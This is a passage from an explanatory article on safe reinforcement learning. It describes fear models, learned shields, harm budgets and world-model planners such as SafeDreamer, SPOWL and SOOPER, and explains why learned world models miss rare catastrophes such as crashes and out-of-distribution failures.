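For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days.

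### Remembering past failures

One remedy for forgetting is to store the failures separately. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first released in 2016) adds a "fear model" that estimates the chance of a catastrophe within a few steps. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm saves the last few states before it in a danger buffer and the episode's earlier states in a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so the safe examples never crowd out the dangerous ones. The agent subtracts the fear model's output, multiplied by a fixed weight, from the value it is learning for each action.

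The number of steps labelled as dangerous before a failure matters. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers first labelled the five steps before each fall as dangerous. On the unsuccessful runs, the fear model predicted danger for exactly those five steps, when it was already too late to save the pole, so the researchers increased the number to 20.

In a toy game where a player earns more reward near the top of a hill but dies by going over the edge, agents with the fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts, while standard agents kept dying periodically. The fear model also raised scores in the Atari games Asteroids and Seaquest. Agents died less in Asteroids but about as often as before in Seaquest. The researchers suspect that the Seaquest agent traded lives for points, which a penalty still allows.

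ShieldPPO, the method in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022), records each catastrophic state-action pair in a table and stops the agent from choosing that action in that state again. Entries in the table aren't lost, and many agents can share it. Ten agents sharing a table reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

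The test environment was a grid in which some tiles occasionally turn to lava. ShieldPPO was the only method to learn the best route in the single-agent task, and it never repeated a mistake, while every other method repeated at least one within 200 episodes. Two cautious agents made fewer mistakes overall because they hardly moved. The grid favours a table because the researchers designed it so that nothing an agent learns about one lava tile applies to another. In most real settings, a network, unlike a table, could generalise from one icy bend to the next.

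ShieldPPO also assumes that the states are discrete, that the mistakes fit in memory, and that the agent learns immediately which action was catastrophic. Shperberg and colleagues call the last assumption strong. If a car crashes, the fatal decision may have come many steps earlier, and the table would have to list that decision rather than the final swerve. They suggest identifying it by replaying accidents in a simulator or asking investigators, as aviation authorities do, but each entry would still require one catastrophe.

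### Checking predictions against a budget

Like ProSh, a more recent design tracks how much harm the agent can still afford. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built it for agents that adapt to a new task from the history of their own attempts, without any change to their parameters. Before deployment, the researchers train an encoder that compresses this history into a latent state, along with several safety critics that estimate future cost from it. At each step, the shield takes the highest of the critics' estimates for each candidate action and computes

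margin = remaining budget − highest predicted future cost.

If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the action's weight by e to the power of the margin. Say the agent has 3 units of budget left. An action with a predicted cost of 2 keeps its full weight, while one with a predicted cost of 5 has a margin of −2 and keeps about 14% of its weight. This makes the agent less likely to exceed its budget, but it still can. Kwon and colleagues made the shield soft because a hard cut-off is sensitive to errors in the critics, and they say their theory doesn't guarantee safety over a whole run.

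They compared agents with and without the shield on five simulated benchmarks. In a dark room where the agent could not sense the obstacles, which were in different places than in training, the shield raised average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. On a simulated running robot, it cut cost by 81% but also cut return by 39%. The latent predictions were least accurate on that task, which may have made the shield overcautious. In two other navigation tasks, the shielded agent incurred more cost than the unshielded one in its first episode or two and less after that, so an agent that faces irreversible harm may not reach the episodes in which the shield helps.

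The shield kept average cost within budget at most settings. Nearly all the exceptions were at budgets close to zero, which is where the budget would have to be set to rule out a catastrophe. At such budgets, a small error in a critic is enough to cause a violation.

### The arithmetic of rare labels

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is harmful. A predictor that always answers "safe" is right 99.9% of the time and useless. Now take a predictor with a risk recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the harmful cases, and a false alarm rate of 1% on harmless ones. Out of 100,000 cases:

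| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful cases | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 harmless cases | 999 | 98,901 |

The predictor raises 1,089 warnings, of which 90 (about 8%) are correct. Its overall accuracy is just under 99.0%, lower than the useless predictor's. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to compare harm predictors, and training a network to maximise it may push the network towards predicting "safe" every time.

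The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half the warnings to be correct at the same recall. If harm were a hundred times rarer, at one case in 100,000, only about one in 1,100 of the original predictor's warnings would be correct.

Twelve warnings for every real danger may be acceptable if the robot only brakes in response. The Pong and Space Invaders agents learned well under a Blocker that erred on the side of false alarms. But if each warning calls a person, that person will soon get used to dismissing them.

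Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, as in the fear model, keeps a network from ignoring the rare dangerous cases, but it also inflates the scores because danger is less common in practice. If the network outputs 0.9 for an action, but only one in 1,000 cases is dangerous, correcting for the true rate lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:999, a probability of about 0.9%. A shield with a 2% risk threshold would block the action based on the raw score but allow it based on the corrected one.

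## How does an agent plan within a harm limit using a learned model?

A planner can compare many courses of action in a learned world model and find a better one, while a harm predictor can only reject an action. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, studied settings where planning a short time ahead is enough to avoid unsafe states. Their agent heavily penalized unsafe trajectories, and they proved that it would avoid unsafe states if its model was accurate enough and certain assumptions held. Later designs also try to handle dangers further ahead.

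### Searching for a safe plan

SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues built for simulated robots, can plan from camera images. Its world model predicts latent states, and a reward model and a cost model score each one. At each decision, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions each.
2. It rolls out every sequence in the world model and adds up the predicted reward and the predicted cost.
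3. It picks out the sequences whose predicted cost is below the limit.
4. If enough sequences qualify, it ranks them by predicted reward. If too few do, it ranks all 500 by predicted cost, lowest first.
5. It takes the highest-ranked sequences and calculates the average and spread of their actions at each step. It then draws the next 500 sequences from bell curves with that average and spread.
6. After six rounds, it draws one sequence from the final bell curves, and the robot carries out only the first action. The planner then starts again from the next image.

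One decision takes 500 × 15 × 6 = 45,000 simulated steps. The robot plans again after every action, so it can correct a poor prediction about step 15 before reaching that step.

The switch in step 4 matters when the robot is already in trouble. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the parcel robot on the canal path draws only five sequences, has a harm limit of 2, needs at least two qualifying sequences, and keeps the best two.

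| Sequence | Predicted reward | Predicted cost on dry paving | Predicted cost on wet paving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed along the edge | 9 | 6 | 30 |
| Half speed along the edge | 7 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Half speed, away from the edge | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Slow, away from the edge | 3 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

On dry paving, four sequences qualify, and the planner keeps the two half-speed ones because they have the highest reward. On wet paving, only stopping qualifies, so the planner ignores reward and keeps "stop" and "slow, away from the edge". Without this rule, it would have only one sequence to build the next round from.

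Huang and colleagues used a cost limit of 2.0 for tasks with camera images. This limit is strict because the planner compares it with the average predicted cost per step multiplied by the length of a whole episode. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a 15-step rollout can contain at most 2 × 15 / 1,000 = 0.03 units of cost, ignoring discounting. If a collision adds 1 unit, any rollout with a clearly predicted collision exceeds the limit.

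The harm limit was set above zero because the cost model may output a small positive number even in a completely safe state. If it did, no sequence would meet a limit of zero, and the planner would always rank sequences by cost alone. The lowest usable limit therefore depends on the cost model's errors.

### A price on harm

A planner that adds up cost over 15 steps can't respond to a hazard 20 steps away. Huang and colleagues therefore made a second version of the planner that also uses a safety critic and a Lagrange multiplier. The multiplier λ acts as an adjustable price on harm. The planner still checks each sequence against the limit, but it ranks the ones that pass by

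predicted reward − λ × predicted long-term cost.

The long-term cost includes the critic's estimate of what will happen after the rollout ends. A sequence can therefore pass the 15-step check and still rank low because it leaves the robot in a dangerous place.

Suppose one sequence has a predicted reward of 10 and a long-term harm of 4, while another has a reward of 7 and a harm of 1. If the planner multiplies harm by a weight of 0.5 and subtracts the result from reward, the sequences score 8 and 6.5, so it chooses the first. At a weight of 2, they score 2 and 5, so it chooses the second. The choice changes at a weight of 1, where both score 6.

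The algorithm sets the penalty weight on harm after each real episode. The weight is higher the further measured harm is above the limit, and it gets an extra increase if harm has risen since the previous episode. If harm stays well below the limit, the weight can fall to zero.

Such a penalty works poorly for rare catastrophes because it depends on harm that has already happened. After 200 uneventful trips along the canal, the penalty could be zero. A finite penalty also never forbids an action, since a large enough reward can outweigh it.

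### Training on imagined rollouts

Simulating 45,000 steps before every action is too slow for some tasks, so the faster version of SafeDreamer uses its world model only during training. It starts from stored real observations, simulates 15 of the policy's actions in the world model, and predicts the reward and harm. It then adjusts the policy to earn more reward with less harm.

The training penalty again uses a price. Write Δ for the predicted cost minus the limit. When the penalty is active, it equals

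λΔ + (μ/2)Δ²,

where μ is a second weight that never decreases during training. The squared term makes a large breach of the limit disproportionately expensive. Doubling Δ doubles the first term but quadruples the second.

Neither approach was better on every task. When the robot had to press buttons among moving obstacles, the planner without a multiplier earned more reward than the trained policy, possibly because it could predict the obstacles' movements as it went along. When the robot had to push a box, its best strategy was to wedge its head into a gap in the box. The trained policy learned to do this, but the planners had difficulty finding the strategy in a limited number of short rollouts.

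### How well SafeDreamer worked

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in 2023 on five image-based tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. The version trained on imagined rollouts earned rewards similar to those of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model agent that also used a Lagrangian method, but its penalties for unsafe behavior were 94.3% lower.

They also compared SafeDreamer with DreamerV3, the agent it is based on, which ignores cost. On a simulated racetrack with barriers, SafeDreamer's average cost per episode was 0.43, compared with 56.36 for DreamerV3, but its reward was about a fifth lower (25.3 against 32.2). In a driving game where skidding counts as harm, SafeDreamer's cost was 0.04, compared with 580.1 for DreamerV3, and its reward was less than 2% lower.

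In the main experiments, the researchers averaged costs over ten episodes at a time. An accident that happens once in a thousand episodes would usually not appear in a set of ten.

Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that had no safety critic but made perfect predictions, because it used the simulator itself as its model. It still struggled among the moving obstacles of the button task, which they attribute to its 15-step horizon. The test only partly separates the effect of horizon length from that of model quality, because the planner sampled just 150 sequences per round to save computing time.

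### Simulating a policy before trusting it

An agent can also use its world model only to check what its policy is about to do. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) built a shield this way in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield learns how the world behaves, which a designer would have to describe for a classical shield, and needs only labels that mark which states break the safety rules.

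The agent learns two policies in the world model: a task policy that maximises reward, and a backup policy that ignores reward and minimises cost. Before each real action, the shield simulates 512 rollouts from the current latent state. Each rollout begins with the task policy's proposed action and then follows the task policy. The rollouts differ because both the policy and the world model involve chance. If at least 99% are safe, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

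The shield is meant to certify that the risk of breaking a rule within the next 30 steps is at most 10%. It requires at least 99% of the 512 rollouts to be safe, so it accepts at most five unsafe ones. The requirement is this strict because the estimated risk may be wrong. The researchers allow for an error of up to 9 percentage points, so if the error stays within that allowance, an estimated risk of at most 1% means a true risk of at most 10%.

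The error comes from the limited number of rollouts and from the world model. To extend the guarantee to a learned model, the researchers assume that the model's next-step probabilities are almost exactly right in every state. With their settings, the permitted error is 0.003 per step. They call this assumption quite strong and suggest that it may be needed only in the states that matter for safety.

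A limit of 10% makes sense in a video game but would be far too loose for the canal path, where one trip in 1,000 ends in the water. Even with a perfect world model, 512 rollouts would contain about 0.5 falls on average, and none in about 60% of checks, so the shield would approve the trip almost every time.

The check also assumes that the agent will keep following its task policy. The probabilistic shield for PAC-MAN instead estimates how safe the agent could be if it acted as cautiously as possible from then on. Simulating the task policy gives an earlier warning because it detects when the agent is heading for danger it could still avoid. But this check doesn't test whether the backup policy can get the agent out of danger. If the backup policy is still poor, handing over control may not help.

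### Looking past the end of a rollout

A drawing of a robot, two vats of acid and a conveyor belt illustrates the limits of a short horizon. The robot can look two squares ahead, so it sees the nearer vat and avoids it. It can also see the conveyor belt, but not that the belt carries anything on it to the second vat. Once the robot steps on, it can't avoid the acid, so a warning two squares before the vat comes too late.

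A longer rollout would reach the acid, but small errors in the world model accumulate with every simulated step. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore keep the rollouts at 15 steps and use a safety critic to estimate the cost after that. With enough training, the critic should assign a high cost to being on the belt, even though the acid lies beyond the rollout. The critic extends the shield's horizon from 15 steps to 30.

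The shield counts a rollout with such an estimate as safe if its total discounted cost is below a threshold. Let C be the cost of breaking a safety rule and γ the discount factor. Breaking a rule at step t adds γ^(t−1) × C to the total, so a violation in the first 30 steps adds at least γ^29 × C, and the shield uses this amount as the threshold. With C = 10 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 7.5. A fall into acid at step 20 would add about 8.3, so the rollout would count as unsafe. A fall at step 40 would add about 6.8, so the rollout would count as safe if it had no other costs.

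Two accidents after step 30 could together exceed the threshold and cause a false alarm. To prevent this, the researchers train the critic as if each episode ended at the first violation. They also train two critics and use the lower estimate, because overestimates make the agent too cautious. Kwon and colleagues' budget shield instead uses the highest of its critics' estimates, which seems better when a missed danger is worse than a false alarm.

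The critic's estimate is also an average, so it can miss a danger that is uncertain. Suppose that half the time, the belt stops before it reaches the acid. The critic would then estimate a cost of at most 5, below the threshold of 7.5. Every rollout that ended on the belt would count as safe, although half would lead to the acid.

### Results in Atari games

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five Atari games with safety rules such as not crashing the car in Enduro and not losing energy in KungFuMaster. They compared DreamerV3 with and without the shield over 10 million interactions and counted every violation during training.

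| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |

The researchers ran each agent only once per game, so chance may account for some of the differences. In Enduro, two older algorithms with no world model and no shield had fewer violations than the shielded agent. The researchers had no clear explanation but suggested that DreamerV3 might not suit the game.

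The shield didn't meaningfully reduce the agents' best scores, and in Seaquest the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because staying safe helps an agent win these games, and they note that the two goals may conflict elsewhere.

Even in KungFuMaster, the shielded agent broke a rule about once every 900 interactions. This is partly because the world model, the critics and the backup policy all start untrained, so the shield offers few guarantees early in training.

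### When the policy and the shield disagree

The two goals do conflict in Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, where the fastest route often crosses a hazard. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, found that adding the shield there made the agents' rewards vary widely. They suspected that the task policy, which was not trained to go around hazards, kept driving back towards the hazard each time the backup policy braked.

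They fixed this by also penalising the task policy for predicted cost. In the easiest task, agents with the shield and a simple penalty had 9,354 violations over a million frames, against 24,996 for a version of DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty and no shield. The shielded agents learned more slowly and ended with a slightly lower average reward, 17.3 against 19.2. In a harder task, violations fell from 52,157 to 29,720, but reward also fell, from 15.8 to 10.6. These figures are averages over five runs.

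The simple penalty became unstable when the researchers extended training to 10 million frames. Two other, more elaborate penalties also reduced the influence of unsafe behaviour on learning, and they remained more stable. A shield can therefore change what the policy learns, even if its designer intended it only as a final safeguard.

### A limit that changes as the agent learns

SafeDreamer's fixed limit is also hard to set. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, tried several fixed limits in a similar planner. When the limit was too low, the agent hardly explored and stopped improving. When they raised it, violations increased exponentially. A limit on each short plan also does little to restrict violations over a whole episode. If each three-step plan may contain one violation, an episode of 200 steps could contain about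 70.

The SPOWL method compares plans with a policy that has learned to be safe. The agent simulates this safe policy from the current state and calculates its average predicted reward and cost. A planned sequence of actions qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least as high and its predicted cost is no higher. This requirement becomes stricter as the safe policy improves.

Before acting, SPOWL makes a second comparison, using its critics to estimate the long-term reward and cost of the plan's first action and of the safe policy's action. The agent follows the plan only if the plan's action is no worse on either measure. It plans three steps ahead and uses the critics to estimate reward and cost beyond that. In the tests, more than 60% of actions came from the planner.

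Latyshev and colleagues compared SPOWL with SafeDreamer and with TD-MPC2, a planning agent that ignores cost. All three received distance-sensor readings instead of images and trained for 5 million steps. Each cell gives average reward, then average cost.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer | SPOWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car drives to a series of goals | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 |
| A small robot drives to goals among many hazards | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 |
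| A small robot presses buttons among moving obstacles | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 |

SafeDreamer was the safest of the three, but mainly because it achieved little. Huang and colleagues had reported high reward for it with both sensor readings and images, but they had altered the sensor readings to make them easier to model, which may explain part of the difference. SPOWL kept much more of the reward in exchange for a small amount of harm. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how severe the harm is, which could range from a scratched bumper to the loss of the robot.

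Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL can also break safety rules early in training. At that stage the safe policy has not yet learned to avoid harm, so a plan that matches it can still do damage.

### Starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) proposes SOOPER, a method that avoids this problem by starting with a policy that is already cautious. The designers might train this policy in a simulator or from existing records. It can be slow and clumsy as long as it stays within the harm limit.

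The agent tries out a more ambitious policy while tracking the harm it has caused so far. Before each action, it adds that harm to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking the action and then following a cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the agent switches to the cautious policy. The estimate is pessimistic because the agent increases the predicted harm wherever its dynamics model is uncertain.

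Suppose the harm limit is 10, the agent has already caused 4 units of harm, and the model predicts 5 more after the next action. The total is 9, so the agent could go ahead. But if a margin of 2 is added for uncertainty, the total is 11, and the agent switches to the cautious policy. As the agent collects data, the margin shrinks, and the same action may become acceptable.

SOOPER also discourages the ambitious policy from triggering handovers. During training in the world model, a rollout ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would then earn. The ambitious policy therefore learns to stay within the budget whenever it can earn more reward that way. In Safety Gym, the earlier shield needed a separate penalty to discourage handovers.

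Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their method SOOPER keeps expected harm within the limit in every training episode. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the actual harm in a single episode can still exceed the limit. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's margins of error contain the true dynamics everywhere. SOOPER outperformed other safe-exploration methods in simulation, and the researchers also ran it on physical hardware.

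The agent in *Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also switches between two policies. It simulates its reward-seeking policy in a world model and switches to a safe policy if the predicted harm exceeds the limit. The safe policy learns to imitate the reward-seeking one as far as safety allows, so the agent can still make progress on the task after switching. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks, the agent had almost no violations using only camera images. Oseni and colleagues report that it learned about 20 times more efficiently than methods without a world model.

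### Robot arms trained in generated video

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the Lagrangian method to a much larger kind of policy, a vision-language-action model, which is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The robot arm must manipulate objects without touching the obstacles around them.

The world model is a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each movement. For each starting scene, the policy proposes 16 courses of action, and the world model generates a video of each. A classifier scores the frames for progress on the task. A harm predictor estimates the chance of touching an obstacle at each step, and a video's harm score is the average of its 16 highest estimates, so that a brief collision isn't averaged away in a long, mostly safe video.

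After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm updates the price of harm η with the rule

new η = old η + 0.05 × (average predicted cost − 0.2),

and never lets it fall below zero. The policy then shifts towards the courses of action that scored well on reward minus η times cost, relative to the others in the batch.

The harm predictor needs examples of collisions, but these came from a simulator, so the robot never has to collide with anything in the real world during this training. For each group of four tasks, the researchers used 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which included collisions.

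The researchers measured how often the robot completed a task without touching an obstacle. With obstacles close to the target object, as in training, it did so in 53.25% of simulated episodes, compared with 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best earlier method. With obstacles further away but in the arm's path, a layout none of the methods had been trained on, the advantage almost vanished, at 49.62% compared with 49.50%. On physical robots, the average was 70.00% over five tasks, though the researchers advise caution because they ran few trials.

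The robot still hit obstacles despite a low predicted cost. In the first simulated test, it completed 64.5% of episodes, counting those with collisions, and it touched an obstacle in about one in six of the completed episodes. At the end of a training run that the researchers examined, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2. They point out that this doesn't show that the robot meets its cost limit in use.

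Performance with the automatically adjusted weight on harm, η, also depended on the weight's starting value. On one task, the share of safe successes was 38% when η started at 0.1, 58% when it started at 0.2, and 26% when it started at 0.6. Training included only 20 to 100 updates, and each one changes η very little. If the average predicted harm were 0.4, 20 updates would raise η by just 0.2. The Lagrangian method is meant to set the weight automatically, but in a short training run the designer still has to choose a suitable starting value.

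On the same task, the researchers tested how much the predicted future helps the harm predictor, which normally receives the current latent state and the next eight proposed movements. Adding the world model's predictions for those eight steps raised safe successes from 48% to 50% but lowered overall successes from 60% to 58%. Giving it only the predictions lowered safe successes to 36%. The researchers suspect that accumulated errors in the predicted states made the harm estimates noisier.

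## Why do learned models miss rare catastrophes?

A learned model misses some catastrophes because nobody labelled the harm, and others because the harm comes after the rollout ends. But a world model can also miss a crash that is half a second away and clearly visible. Some causes are in the training data, others are in how the model learns and predicts, and one is in the planner that uses it.

### Dangers that ended safely

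Driving world models learn mostly from recordings of ordinary traffic. Crashes are rare on public roads, and the safety drivers who make these recordings steer or brake out of most trouble, so almost all the dangerous moments in the recordings end well. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) calls this a survivorship bias, because the model learns what follows a dangerous situation only from the cases in which nobody crashed. If the parcel robot has skidded ten times at the canal bend and stopped short of the water each time, its world model will probably predict that skids end on the path.

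The researchers tested for this bias with dashcam videos of 100 real accidents. They started each world model about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the impact. The model received the current image and the path the car actually took, and generated the next 25 frames. It had to predict how everyone else on the road would move. Reviewers then judged whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had produced it.

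When started half a second before impact, two existing models rarely predicted the collision: Vista did in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. They predicted it even less often when started earlier. The researchers' own "neutral world model", whose training data also included accident videos, predicted it in 86%. Uncertainty about the future can't explain such a gap, since very little can change in half a second.

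The videos from Vista and GEM left out the crashes in several ways. Most often, the car with the camera left the path the researchers had specified, for example by stopping. In other videos the gap between the vehicles never closed, either because they moved at the same speed or because the scene froze. These two errors accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In the rest of the crash-free videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. In one scene, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide, but the van vanished in Vista's version and the car stopped in GEM's.

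Videos in which the car leaves its specified path are a particular problem for a planner. If the planner is scoring "keep going" but the video shows the car stopping, it gives the dangerous action the score for the cautious one.

The neutral model could have learned to predict too many collisions, because crashes made up 41% of its training samples. The researchers checked this on 150 clips without collisions. On 50 uneventful clips from the same collection as the accident videos, the neutral model showed a false collision in 8% (four clips), compared with 2% for each of the other models. On 100 clips of routine driving from another collection, no model exceeded 1%. These samples are small, but the neutral model clearly did not just expect a crash in every dashcam video.

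Better predictions also led to better choices. The researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart in six trials, then used the recorded images to compare braking with driving on. From each trial, they took five decisions from before the dummy began to cross and five from after.

| Model | Correctly drove on before the crossing | Correctly braked during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
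| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |

All three of the neutral model's mistakes were braking a little early, just before the dummy started to move. In Vista's videos, the dummy often stayed the same distance from the van even as the van kept driving. A separate test used 200 benchmark scenes in which two driving policies disagreed and only one succeeded. Using the neutral model to choose between the policies gave an average driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 using Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better policy.

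A person drove the van throughout. The model could not have driven it, because it takes about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the accident videos, because the neutral model had a different training objective as well, though the videos probably explain much of the gap.

### Small details in a large average

Training adjusts a world model to reduce its average error. For a video model, that average usually covers every part of every frame, and most of a frame is road, sky and buildings.

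The neutral model stores each frame as a 40-by-64 grid of 2,560 cells. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers ten cells, and erasing the pedestrian causes an error of 1 in each, for a total of 10. A slight blur that causes an error of 0.01 in each of the other 2,550 cells adds up to 25.5. If every cell counts equally, sharpening the background reduces the training error more than keeping the pedestrian does. If pedestrians step into the road in only one clip in 1,000, keeping them reduces the average training error by only a thousandth as much.

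The researchers therefore gave extra weight to cells that contain other road users, on top of the basic weight of 1 that every cell has. When they removed the extra weight, road users in the generated videos followed their prescribed movements less closely, especially pedestrians. That test measured control over movement, not whether the model foresaw crashes.

Measures of video quality can miss the same errors as the training objective, since a video in which the van vanishes may look realistic. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of how such models fail, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that realistic images may conceal errors about causes and physics.

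A predicted collision can also have little effect on the score a planner calculates. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that looks 16 steps, or 1.6 seconds, ahead. A collision would enter the predicted reward at only one of those steps, and discounting would reduce its effect further. The effect would also depend on how well the reward model handles an event that was rare in its training data.

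They added a harm predictor that estimates, for each of a plan's 16 steps, the probability that a collision has happened by then. In training, each collision label counts 20 times as much as a no-collision label. The planner averages the 16 probabilities and subtracts a multiple of that average from the plan's score. A collision that is certain to happen at the first step gives an average of 1, and one that is certain to happen at the ninth gives 0.5, so an early crash lowers the score more than a late one.

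### Two situations, one latent state

A world model can also lose information about a danger when it compresses what the agent observes into a latent state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something the agent needs to know to act safely. If the model maps both histories to the same latent state, a harm predictor that uses only that state cannot tell them apart.

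Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and a shield checks each push. The maze contains a block that appears in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. A push counts as hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the push or while it brakes afterwards.

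The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so the same push was hazardous in one and safe in the other. They then compared three sources for the shield's latent state: an ordinary world model, the same kind of model with harm labels added to its training, and a separate encoder trained on harm labels alone. They set each shield to accept about 2% of all hazardous pushes.

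| Source of the latent state | Pairs the shield told apart | Block hazards accepted | Safe pushes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| World model with harm labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The ordinary world model's input images showed the block, but its latent state had almost no trace of it. The latent states for the two scenes in a pair typically differed by about a hundred-thousandth of the usual distance between unrelated hazardous scenes. The shield rejected the push in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116, so it was wrong about one scene in every pair.

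This did not show in the overall figures. All three shields had a risk recall of about 98% across all hazards, because the ball's position and speed are enough to predict many of the wall collisions. The block caused so few of the hazards that a shield could miss 15% of those and still meet its target. A test that reports a single recall figure could likewise fail to show that a model misses a rare catastrophe.

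The ordinary world model had learned mainly to predict its own next latent state, and Mootz and colleagues note that an encoder can do this well while keeping only features that are irrelevant for control. Adding harm labels to the model's training changed little. A shortage of accidents was not the problem, because 16.8% of the recorded pushes were hazardous.

The blind spot made the agent less safe and less useful. With no shield, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals and hit the block in 11% of episodes. With a shield on the ordinary world model's latent state, it hit the block in 3% of episodes but reached only 39% of the goals. With the separate encoder, it hit the block in 1% and again reached 72% of the goals, although it touched the walls more often than with the other shields (6% of episodes, against 1% or less). These results come from one maze and one world model. A separate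 encoder also can't recover anything the camera didn't capture.

### Actions that seem to change nothing

Training on data without failures can also cause a model to mispredict the effects of the agent's own actions. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a world model only on collision-free runs of a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers around an obstacle. Many of the recordings came from close to the obstacle, but the steering there varied little, because a vehicle that steered the wrong way would have crashed and its run would have been excluded.

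As a result, the model's predictions near the obstacle barely changed with the steering, even though steering turns the vehicle just as much there as anywhere else. The parcel robot could have the same problem if it had braked at the canal bend on every recorded trip. Its model might then predict a safe passage whether or not the robot brakes.

Yu and colleagues show how such a model can be accurate on the recorded actions and wrong about others close to them. Let d be the size of a change in steering. Suppose that the true next state moves by at least m × d, while the model's prediction moves by at most L × d, with L smaller than m. If the model's error on the recorded action is ε₀, then

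error on the changed action ≥ (m − L) × d − ε₀.

With m = 1, L = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.05, a steering change of 0.5 gives an error of at least 0.35, seven times the error on the recorded action. Planning requires comparing alternative actions like this one. The wrong prediction also closely resembles the training data, so a method that flags unfamiliar predictions may miss it.

To fix this, the researchers penalize the model during training when it responds too weakly to a change in action, but only where it has plenty of data. They tested the penalty on a physical robot that drove past obstacles under random commands, with a shield that rejected unfamiliar predictions. Over 50 trials, the share without a collision rose from 90% to 100% with the best of three ways of measuring unfamiliarity, and from 15% to 75% with the worst. The penalty makes the model respond more strongly, but it can't ensure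 that the response is correct.

A harm predictor can even learn the opposite of an action's real effect. People brake hard when they are in danger, so hard braking and collisions often appear together in driving data. Qu and colleagues warn that a predictor trained on such data can learn that braking makes a collision more likely. To prevent this, they copy each recorded sequence of actions, make the braking harder in the copy, and penalise the predictor if it rates the copy as riskier. Harder braking is not always safer, though, since a car that brakes hard can be hit from behind.

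### A safe ending where the data stop

A world model may make false predictions about situations outside its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of two zones. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model simulated a drive into that zone, the car "teleported" to a safe place.

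Seo and colleagues explain that generative world models often predict something familiar when given an unfamiliar input. The model has latent states for a car on open ground but none for a car inside the zone. In most data sets the familiar states are also the safe ones, so the model tends to err by predicting safety.

One invented escape can be enough to mislead a shield. The shield in this work rates each latent state z with a value V(z), which is negative if the agent can no longer avoid failure. Leaving out discounting, the rule is

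V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}.

Here ℓ(z) is negative if z is a failure, z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum runs over all actions the agent could take. Suppose the car can turn left, turn right or go straight, and all three lead to disaster, with a true value of −1 each. If the model wrongly predicts that turning right leads to an escape with a value of +0.5, the maximum is +0.5. The shield then rates the state as safe as long as the car hasn't already failed. The backup policy picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it would turn right, even though that also leads to disaster.

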